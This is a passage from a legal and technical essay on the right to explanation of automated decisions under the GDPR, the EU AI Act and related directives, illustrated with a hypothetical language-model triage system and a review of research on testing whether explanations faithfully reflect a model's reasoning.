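Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps its holder takes to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Recital 63 of the GDPR states that access to personal data shouldn't harm trade secrets, but that protecting them shouldn't lead to withholding all information.

Under the CJEU's case law, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court. That body, rather than the controller, weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A member state can't decide the matter in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

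The secrets to be protected will often belong to the company that developed the model rather than to the hospital. The procedure covers third parties' secrets too, but it depends on the controller having the information and being able to pass it on. A hospital that reaches the model only through the developer's servers may have only notes and scores to hand over, so it would need a contract that obliges the developer to cooperate.

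Trade secrets may cause fewer disputes than companies expect, because a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation. A few sentences about one patient's note reveal very little of a model with billions of parameters. Bulk requests carry more risk, because someone could use thousands of such explanations to reconstruct how the model behaves.

### How authorities and courts have applied the judgment

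The Austrian authority responded within two weeks with a circular to the trade association for financial services (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority wrote that a high standard now applies, that a general description of the procedure and principles probably won't be enough, and that the information must relate to the person's individual case. It also reminded companies that it can fine them for inadequate answers.

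On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court in Vienna applied the CK judgment to another credit agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had sent the complainant a three-page reply in 2018 and denied making any automated decisions. The proceedings revealed that it had given companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" value of 2 for this person, both indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency invoked trade secrets but never specified which information was secret and, despite repeated requests, didn't submit it to the court. The court rejected the defence and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

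German courts have moved in a similar direction. In November 2025 the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA, the credit agency from the Court's 2023 ruling on scores, had to explain the individual factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96%. A lender had rejected the consumer's loan application after receiving the score. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes SCHUFA's existing explanations as generic. If other courts also insist on weights, controllers that use language models will have trouble complying, because such a model has no fixed weight for "history of anxiety" to look up.

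On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited who can claim an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a poor score could have led it to automatically refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that a concrete decision about him had followed, or how it affected him.

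People often don't know what a company did with their score, so it can be difficult to prove that the score strongly influenced the company's decision. The Regional Court in Bayreuth made this easier in April 2025. According to the headnotes of LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), if a company pays an agency for its scores, the court presumes that the score had this influence unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption covers only the score's influence, so it wouldn't establish that the company made a decision.

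The patient who waited has a stronger claim to an explanation under the Austrian approach, because the hospital assigned them a triage level and acted on it. If a nurse had overruled a patient's low score, that patient would probably get no explanation of it.

### Whether the ruling makes decisions harder to contest

In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the judgment allows controllers to calm people with explanations that don't help them challenge anything. He writes that because the Court excludes highly technical information, controllers alone produce and select the explanations, and they have an interest in avoiding blame. He adds that some models can't be explained reliably, since different interpretations of the same model may contradict each other. In his view, people have "a right to an explanation", but the explanation need not be accurate.

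Metikoš also expects the trade secret procedure to cause delay, because authorities and courts are already overloaded. People may be satisfied anyway. Research on procedural justice has found that they can value transparency and a chance to take part even when neither affects the outcome, which is why Metikoš compares explanations to a sedative. He prefers simpler models that experts can interpret directly, at least in high-stakes situations.

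The best reply to Metikoš is that the judgment requires accuracy. An account of something the system didn't do is not an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the real profiling. The ruling also holds that a formula is not a sufficient explanation for a layperson, but it doesn't stop authorities and courts from obtaining the formula and having an expert examine it. This procedure worked against a controller in the May 2025 case, where the agency lost its trade secret defence when it failed to submit the information.

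The Austrian cases do support Metikoš on delay, however. The complainant in the May 2025 case filed in December 2018 and waited almost six and a half years for the order, although the last part of that wait was for the CJEU. CK won a final ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. An explanation that arrives after several years may help with a compensation claim, but it is too late to help someone get a phone contract or an earlier place in the emergency department.

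His point about reliability also holds in a narrower form. People have a right to an accurate explanation but lack the means to tell whether they have received one. This matters more for language models than for the credit formulas courts have dealt with so far, because even an expert with full access may be unable to confirm the stated reason. In a related piece, *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš grants that the ruling both strengthens and weakens people's ability to assess such systems, which seems a fairer verdict than the sedative comparison.

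### What legal experts thought of actual explanations

The judgment doesn't name any technical method that would satisfy it. Before the judgment, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues had asked legal experts to assess some existing methods for *The explanation dialogues* (2025). They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and six follow-up interviews lasted about half an hour each.

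The participants had to imagine that they were the in-house legal adviser of a bank that used a model to predict the risk of each loan application and rejected those that scored 0.5 or more. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the researchers had trained it on German credit data. Every participant considered two rejected customers, one whom the model had correctly classified as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified.

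Participants saw three explanations for each customer. One was always a chart, made with a method called SHAP, of the factors that mattered most to the model overall. The other two came at random from three that concerned the individual customer: a SHAP chart with an attribution for each of the customer's details, a table made with the DiCE method showing altered applications that the model would have accepted, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one for the actual rejection and one for a different result.

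The overall chart did worst. Participants found it hard to understand and of little use for contesting the decision, and several asked for information about the customer's own case. This fits the Court's later view that a description of the system isn't enough. Some participants thought the individual SHAP chart showed customers where to inquire further, while others found it confusing or even misleading, and a few would have preferred plain text. LORE drew the most mixed reactions, from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible", though only four participants had seen it.

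DiCE came closest to the kind of explanation the Court would later suggest. A small majority of participants considered it suitable for contesting the decision, but participants didn't think it would let customers check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One participant's response illustrates Metikoš's idea of an explanation as a sedative. The participant called DiCE "great to make a customer happy" because it showed how to improve a later application, but found that it didn't help to assess the risk of discrimination.

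Some interviewees wanted explanations to also include a justification. A method can show that a customer's savings lowered the score without showing why a bank is justified in treating savings that way. This gap is even more serious for the triage patient. "History of anxiety" may really have lowered the score, and the patient's best objection would be that it's a bad medical reason for making someone with chest pain wait. The hospital would have to answer that objection, because analyzing the model can't show whether the reason is medically sound.

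State and colleagues found no single method that complied with the GDPR. They recommend combining general and individual information, adding plain text to charts, avoiding mathematics, and letting readers open further layers of detail. The study had only nine participants, too few to represent the legal profession, and its customer data came from forms with named fields rather than free text. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that the explanations were true to the model. The study therefore offers evidence about whether explanations are intelligible and useful, but not about whether experts would notice a false one. Participants' answers differed little depending on whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer.

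### Requirements for testing the methods

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment demands the following of an explanation:

1. It describes the procedure and principles actually applied to this person's data, so it has to be faithful to what the system did.
2. It covers the result in the person's own case as well as the general working of the system.
3. It lets the person understand which of their data the system used.
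4. It is concise and intelligible to a layperson, which excludes a bare formula and a full list of steps.
5. It gives the person enough of the reasons to express a view and contest the decision.
6. The controller provides it however complex the system is, and submits any information it considers secret to an authority or court.

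## The AI Act and other EU laws that require explanations

If a nurse reads the patient's note, sees the score of 0.35 and then makes the decision, the hospital can argue that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply and that it doesn't have to explain the logic. Three newer EU laws apply to decisions that a person makes with the help of a program. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest. The other two are directives on consumer credit and on work through online platforms.

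### Who can ask, and for what

Article 86 of the AI Act, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", gives this right to people affected by a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system, if the system's use is listed in Annex III. The Commission publishes the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, so at the emergency desk it is the hospital. The company that developed the model is the provider, and it has no obligation to the patient under Article 86.

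This division works less well when one company sells scores to another, as SCHUFA does to banks. SCHUFA runs the system, but the bank decides on the loan, arguably without using the system. Article 86, read literally, might then apply to neither. A court could avoid this result by treating the score itself as a decision, as the Court of Justice did under the GDPR.

The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, the same test as in Article 22. The person must also "consider" that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The patient therefore has to show that the decision was significant but doesn't have to prove that the wait damaged their health, because their own view of the harm is enough.

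The deployer owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", and the other is "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose a nurse accepted the level that the model proposed. The hospital might write:

> A language model scored your note 0.35 and proposed that you wait. A nurse saw the score, examined you and agreed, because your pulse and blood pressure were normal.

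The first sentence and the start of the second describe the system's role, and the rest gives the main elements of the decision. The reply doesn't explain why the note scored 0.35, and the wording of Article 86 doesn't clearly require it to. A hospital could send this reply without using any technical method for explaining models.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs, and how the system used them to reach the outcome. This is close to what the Court of Justice requires under the GDPR but goes well beyond the wording of Article 86. The best support for BEUC's position is Recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The law firm Steptoe includes the same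 purpose in its summary of Article 86, *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*.

The right answer probably depends on how much the nurse relied on the score. A nurse who examined the patient has their own reasons, which the patient can dispute. If the nurse had only the score, the score is the main element of the decision, and a letter that doesn't explain it gives the patient almost nothing to challenge.

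### Which systems the right covers

Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The entry on essential services includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, pricing of life and health insurance, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The triage model is therefore on the list, but many other hospital uses aren't. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, but Article 86 applies to such a system only if Annex III also lists it.

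Article 86 also excludes one of the eight areas, critical infrastructure. According to Steptoe, the exclusion covers systems meant as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If a grid operator cut the power to a street on the advice of a language model that had read fault reports, a resident who depends on a dialysis machine at home couldn't demand an explanation under Article 86. The 2026 amendment to the Act narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that systems meant purely for convenience or efficiency no longer count. That doesn't help the resident, because the infrastructure entry lists only safety components, and a system that no longer counts as one is no longer on the list.

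Some systems used in a listed area are not classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document this decision and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their health or reliability.

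A language model that condenses a benefit claimant's file for a caseworker might fall under the exemption for preparatory tasks, in which case the claimant has no right to an explanation under Article 86. But if the summary ends with "claimant appears unreliable", the model has evaluated the person, and the exemption should not apply. The same model can produce both kinds of summary, depending on the file and the prompt, so a provider that claims the exemption is taking a risk.

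Article 86(2) allows further exceptions under EU or national law. These are most likely in policing and migration, where authorities often have legal grounds to withhold their reasons.

### What is left for Article 86 to do

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to explanation applies "only to the extent that" other EU law doesn't already provide it. Shortly before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc questioned how much this right would add if the GDPR already contained one, but argued that it could still prove useful. This doubt is stronger now because the Court of Justice has since confirmed the GDPR right. When a model alone decides which patients wait, a patient should use Article 15 of the GDPR, and Article 86 probably adds little or nothing.

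Article 86 should be used mainly in decisions where a human takes a meaningful part. It doesn't contain the word "solely", so a hospital can't avoid it just by showing that its nurses actually review the scores. Involving a nurse would change which explanation the hospital owes, but the hospital would still have to give one.

Recital 171 casts some doubt on this, because it describes decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, whereas the article requires only that the output be a basis. If courts followed the recital, Article 86 would cover decisions that rest mainly but not solely on a model. The SCHUFA judgment already covers many of those decisions, because it treats a score as an automated decision when someone else draws strongly on it. It is hard to imagine someone basing a decision mainly on a score without drawing strongly on it. The recital's wording would therefore leave Article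 86 with very little to cover, at least where a second organisation supplies the score. That is a good reason to follow the article's wording, and a recital can't narrow an article in any case.

The two rights can also overlap in part. In a solely automated case, someone might argue that the GDPR covers the logic but not every "main element" of the decision, such as the hospital's reason for choosing a threshold of 0.5. The phrase "to the extent that" would then let Article 86 cover the remaining elements. This reading is reasonable, but Article 86 would add little, since the Court already requires controllers to explain the result as well as the system.

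Another reason people who have both rights will usually prefer the GDPR is that a controller that ignores an access request can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Article 86 isn't on the AI Act's list of provisions whose breach leads to large fines. Each member state sets the penalties for other infringements of the Act, so the penalty for ignoring an Article 86 request may vary a lot from country to country.

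### Articles 13, 14 and 26(11)

Papers on explainable AI often mistakenly cite other articles of the AI Act, usually Article 13, as giving people a right to explanation. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions for use. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can do to help explain its output. This information is for the deployer, such as a hospital, and Article 13 gives patients no right to see it.

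Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A display that highlights "history of anxiety" for the nurse could help to meet Article 14, but it wouldn't satisfy Article 86, because the patient doesn't see it.

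Article 26(11) requires deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This duty benefits the patient directly, but it doesn't require the deployer to explain any particular decision, and a notice in the waiting room could meet it. Recital 93 adds that the deployer should mention the right to an explanation under Article 86, which would help because few patients will have heard of it.

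The duties depend on each other in practice. Without an Article 26(11) notice, the patient may not know there is anything to ask about. If the provider gives the hospital nothing useful under Article 13, the hospital may be unable to say much about the score.

A hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a triage tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The chatbot's original developer must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Since the 2026 amendment, a developer that breaks this duty risks a large fine under the Act.

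### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and is separate from the proposal to change the GDPR. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postpones the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

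Articles 13, 14 and 26(11) are all in those sections, so the amendment delays them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions in the Act's article on dates covers it, so it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* supports this in general terms, noting that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't address.

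People probably can't use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2) in Section 1 of Chapter III, doesn't apply until December 2027. Although Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which nobody has postponed, the annex itself refers back to Article 6(2). The exemption for low-risk tasks in Article 6(3) is also on hold. If Article 86 applied without these two provisions, it would cover more systems today than it will in 2028, which can't be what the lawmakers intended.

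A patient who won that argument would probably still lose because of Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the Chapter III date in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. This rule covers every triage model now in use. Recital 39 of the amendment extends the grace period to later copies of the same type and model. A hospital that installs a triage model in 2029 could therefore fall outside Article 86 if the provider first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

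Language models may lose this protection sooner than other software because developers replace them so often. Replacing a triage tool's model with a newer one looks like a significant change in design. Lowering the tool's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 is harder to classify, even though it might change the result for more patients than replacing the model would.

### Consumer credit and platform work

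The two directives are more useful at present. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most non-mortgage consumer loans of up to €100,000. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the program is not AI and does not make the decision.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort the payments on an applicant's bank statements into categories such as rent and gambling, and a loan officer then decides. The applicant can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The explanation might reveal, for example, that the model labelled a payment to a toy shop as gambling. The applicant can also state their view and have the bank review the assessment and the decision.

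The lender has this duty even if it bought the score from an agency. That settles who must give the explanation, which was the difficulty in the SCHUFA case, but a lender that knows only the score will need the agency's help to explain it. The directive wouldn't have helped CK, the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because paying for a phone service month by month isn't normally credit.

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had to transpose it into national law by 2 December 2026. Under Article 11, these workers can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, if the system is used for decisions that significantly affect them. The platform can explain orally or in writing, and must provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts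 and reasons behind the decision.

Article 11 is stricter for the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment. The platform must send written reasons, even if the worker hasn't asked for them, no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must give a substantiated reply within two weeks. Under another article, only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, so suspensions like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would now be unlawful even if the platform explained them.

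A platform might use a language model to read customers' complaints and flag couriers for rudeness, and a manager might suspend a courier after reading the flag. Under the GDPR, the platform could argue that the manager made the decision. That argument would not help under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, which also covers decisions that an automated system supported. The platform owes the courier the reasons for the suspension, and "the system flagged your account" would hardly be enough.

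| Law | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and a request | Controller | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Deployer | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
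| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, and a request | Lender | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that an automated system took or supported | Digital labour platform | Explanation of the decision, a contact person, and written reasons for serious decisions |

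The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so they apply directly, but member states have to turn both directives into national law first. If a member state is late, a courier there generally can't rely on the directive against a private platform.

Annex III also lists credit scoring and the management of workers. People are most likely to use Article 86 in areas like these, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the right, so the directives will replace it in many of these cases. Article 86 will still apply in areas such as school admissions, ordinary recruitment, welfare benefits, insurance and triage, when a human has real influence on the decision.

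### The first cases at the Court of Justice

Bulgaria's Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two cases. In C-806/24, referred in November 2024, the telecoms company Yettel is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the automated calculation of his invoices falls under Article 86 (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

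*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 17 questions from a Sofia court. The court asks, among other things, whether the customer may learn which algorithm calculates the invoices and what data go into it, and whether a court can demand the source code. It also asks whether a consumer can be made to pay part of the legal costs when the company explained its algorithm only after suing.

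The case is poorly suited to a ruling on Article 86 because phone bills aren't in Annex III, and software that adds up charges by fixed rules may not be AI under the Act's definition. The Sofia court sent a second set of questions in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected them that December as manifestly inadmissible because the request didn't contain enough information about why an answer was needed or how the EU provisions related to national law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The first set was still awaiting a decision in May 2026, when Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither Bulgarian case could succeed under Article 86 yet.

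The other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. A court expert wrote a report using software that generates automated results, then checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The Sofia court has asked whether such software is high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended for use by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and EU Law Radar thinks that, read literally, it doesn't cover this software, since an expert isn't a judicial authority. It adds that the risk of error and opacity is the same whoever runs the software, and suggests applying the SCHUFA test by asking whether the judge draws strongly on the output.

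The answers to two of the ten questions would matter well beyond expert reports. The Sofia court asks whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations. EU Law Radar points out that requiring this would make most proprietary software unusable in court, but that otherwise the terms of a software licence could limit how much anyone has to explain. The Sofia court also asks whether an expert satisfies the right to explanation simply by verifying the result from experience. If the Court accepted this, a hospital could answer the triage patient by writing that a nurse had checked the score and found it reasonable. The patient would learn who endorsed the decision but none of its main elements, which is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 86.

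The Court might not answer either question, because the Sofia court also asks whether it can seek a ruling on provisions that don't apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied. If the answer to both is no, the first real interpretation of Article 86 will probably come from a dispute that arises after December 2027.

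## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

Suppose the hospital answers the patient's request by writing that the system rated the case as less urgent because their pulse and blood pressure were normal. A doctor would find this explanation plausible. But if someone deletes both readings from the note and the score stays at 0.35, the readings probably did not affect it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. The letter about blood pressure is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose night staff abbreviate "history" to "hx", and few night patients in the training data were urgent cases. The model might then give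 a lower score to any note containing "hx". A letter that told the patient this would be faithful, but the patient would probably think it was a mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when it has legal consequences. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. Similarly, if the triage patient accepts the explanation about blood pressure, they have no reason to object to the use of their anxiety.

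Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't show that it is faithful, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

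Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested in three language models whether highlighted words that overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence also did better on a test of faithfulness. The correlation was below 0.04 in every model. The sample of about 400 texts per model was large enough to detect a strong link, but not to rule out a weak one.

### Whether the law requires a faithful explanation

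The best argument that the GDPR requires faithfulness still rests on the phrase "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice repeated in its formal answer to the Vienna court. The purpose of the right supports the same reading, because a patient contesting a decision gains nothing by disputing a blood pressure reading that did not affect it.

However, neither the GDPR nor the judgment sets a standard for how closely an explanation must match what the model did. The Court's terms, such as "concise" and "intelligible", mostly concern whether the reader can understand the explanation. The Court prescribed no test or margin of error, and it accepted that controllers may simplify. Simplifying always loses information, so a simplified explanation can't match the model completely. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about explanations in general. They call a strictly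 faithful explanation a "unicorn" and recommend judging faithfulness by degree. A hospital could argue that the law requires only a clear and reasonable letter written in good faith.

This objection shows that the law doesn't settle how faithful an explanation must be, but not that a false reason is acceptable. "'History of anxiety' lowered your score" is true, even though it omits that the phrase matters far more next to "chest pain", whereas the letter about blood pressure is false. Cases between these two will be harder to judge, such as a letter that names only the third most important phrase.

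American law is more explicit about credit refusals. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation, which requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender also may not leave out a principal reason. The rules do not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons, so lenders that use complex models still have to work out what an accurate reason is.

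### Removing the cited words

Most tests of faithfulness on text rely on a simple idea. If certain words led to the output, the output should change when someone removes them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two measures based on it:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without the cited words})$$

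$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{cited words only})$$

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model becomes less confident without the cited words. For sufficiency, a low number is good because it means the cited words alone are enough to keep the model confident.

The triage model predicted "not urgent" with a probability of 0.65, which is 1 minus the score of 0.35. If the two phrases are treated as the whole note, the earlier invented scores give these results:

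| Cited as the reason for waiting | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with only it | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "history of anxiety" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.30 |
| "chest pain" | 0.95 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both phrases | 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

"History of anxiety" does better on both measures. Without it, the model would have rated the patient as urgent. Removing "chest pain" makes the model more confident that the patient can wait, so a letter that gave chest pain as the reason for the wait would be wrong. DeYoung and colleagues also treat a negative comprehensiveness value as a sign that the cited words were not the reason.

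The sufficiency result is less impressive than it looks. A note with neither phrase gets 0.90 for "not urgent", so an explanation that cited nothing would score 0.65 − 0.90 = −0.25. Citing "history of anxiety" improves on that by only 0.05. The model rates patients "not urgent" unless something in the note suggests an emergency, so almost any harmless phrase would look sufficient. Comprehensiveness is therefore the more informative measure for patients told to wait.

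Removing one phrase at a time can miss a cause when a note contains the same information twice. If the note also mentioned "known panic disorder", removing either phrase alone might change nothing, so both would appear irrelevant even though together they caused the patient's wait. The tester would have to remove both at once, which requires knowing that they contain the same information.

### What the explanation claims

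Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three measures (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity checks whether a set of attributions correctly predicts how much the score will change. In their view, a list of cited words is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depended on those words, or that those words would have been enough to produce it. Each claim needs its own test, so they don't conclude that one measure is right and the others are wrong.

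Their credit example shows how this choice can affect which reasons an applicant is given. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the short history and the heavy use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

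The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This fits a claim that the result depended on certain data better than a claim that those data were sufficient to produce it. It would help for a hospital to state the claim explicitly, because an expert can check "without this phrase you would have seen a doctor at once" much more easily than "this phrase was important".

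### Text with words missing

Deleting "history of anxiety" from the short example leaves a note that staff might well have typed. In a long note, the cited words may be scattered, and deleting them can leave fragments unlike anything in the model's training data. The main flaw of erasure tests is that a change in the score may then come from the missing information or just from the strange text. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), generative models may also refuse to answer when the input looks unnatural, or rely on what they learned in training and give the same answer whatever the tester removes.

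One solution is to retrain the model. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers also delete the supposedly important words from the training texts, then train a new model on what remains. If it performs much worse than a model trained with random words removed, the deleted words mattered. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that this takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one in use. The second objection is the serious one for the right to explanation, because the retrained model isn't the one that decided the patient should wait.

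Madsen and colleagues instead prepare the model for the test during the last stage of training. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact. In the other half, they replace a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a blank placeholder, so the model learns to handle texts with gaps.

To test an explanation, researchers mask the most important tenth of the words, for example, then recalculate which of the remaining words matter most and mask another tenth, until no words are left. The explanation counts as faithful if the model's performance falls further than when they mask random words. They also run a statistical check that the masked texts still resemble what the model has learned to process. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

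The researchers tested the method on 16 classification datasets with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, but not on generative models. The method would suit a triage classifier that the hospital or its supplier trains, since the tested model is then the one that makes the decisions. It is of little help to a hospital that has already bought a finished model.

Other researchers have proposed variations on this idea. *F-Fidelity* (2024) gives the model extra training for the evaluation so that it can handle altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty reply that this shows how faithful the explanations would be if the model understood such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know how faithful they are for the model as deployed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, no erasure test could show that an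 explanation is faithful if the model hasn't had this training.

### Comparing the tests with one another

Basu and Chakraborty hold the model fixed and test an explanation in two ways. They keep the fifth of the words that the explanation ranks highest, and either delete the rest or replace them with words from other texts. They then compare the result with those from 50 random selections of the same number of words. In their illustration, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation cites "gorgeous" and "seductive". The cited words beat 92% of the random selections when the other words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced.

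In 5 of 28 comparisons across seven models and four English tasks, replacing words instead of deleting them changed whether there was positive evidence of faithfulness. In the most extreme case, the share of random word selections that the explanation beat fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. When words were deleted, 18 of 56 explanations did worse on average than random words. An ordinary erasure score could easily hide this because it includes no comparison with random words, and removing almost any words tends to make a model less confident.

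However, their formula would need changing before a hospital could use it. It scores the model's output for an empty text as 0 and its output for the full text as 1. For the triage note, those outputs are 0.90 and 0.65, so lower outputs get higher scores. "History of anxiety" would get −0.2 and "chest pain" 2.8, which makes the wrong phrase look much better.

*DocXEval* (2026) compared how faithfulness measures rank explanation methods for models that process documents. Five of the measures, including sufficiency, correlated strongly, but two didn't correlate with any of the others. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since measures that all delete words can share the same flaw. Measurements also disagree for the reasoning text of generative models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that faithfulness rates for the same texts varied by 12.9 percentage points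 depending on the classifier used to judge them.

Scores from different models are also hard to compare. According to *Normalized AOPC* (2024), a model's inner workings limit how high or low its erasure scores can go. For the triage note, the highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.45. Another supplier's model might never exceed 0.10 on the same note, even with the best available explanation. A hospital therefore shouldn't choose between two products by comparing their raw scores.

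Controllers can also pick a test that their method is bound to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Some methods guarantee this by design, so passing is no evidence that each word received the right share.

### Checking the tests against known reasons

Researchers can evaluate a faithfulness test properly only if they know why the model gave its output, and one way to know is to plant the reason. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used planted rules under which certain words trigger a particular decision. When any one of several words was enough, removing words one at a time identified the triggers with a precision of only 64% to 66%. The best methods, which try many combinations of words, reached about 97% to 99%. An erasure test, which removes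 words in order of importance, ranked the methods here in the same order as the known answers did, which is good evidence for the test. But the rules were much simpler than anything a model is likely to learn from triage notes.

*F-Fidelity* takes one explanation method and makes it worse in steps, so the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. Its measure recovered this ranking more reliably than existing measures on images, time series and text.

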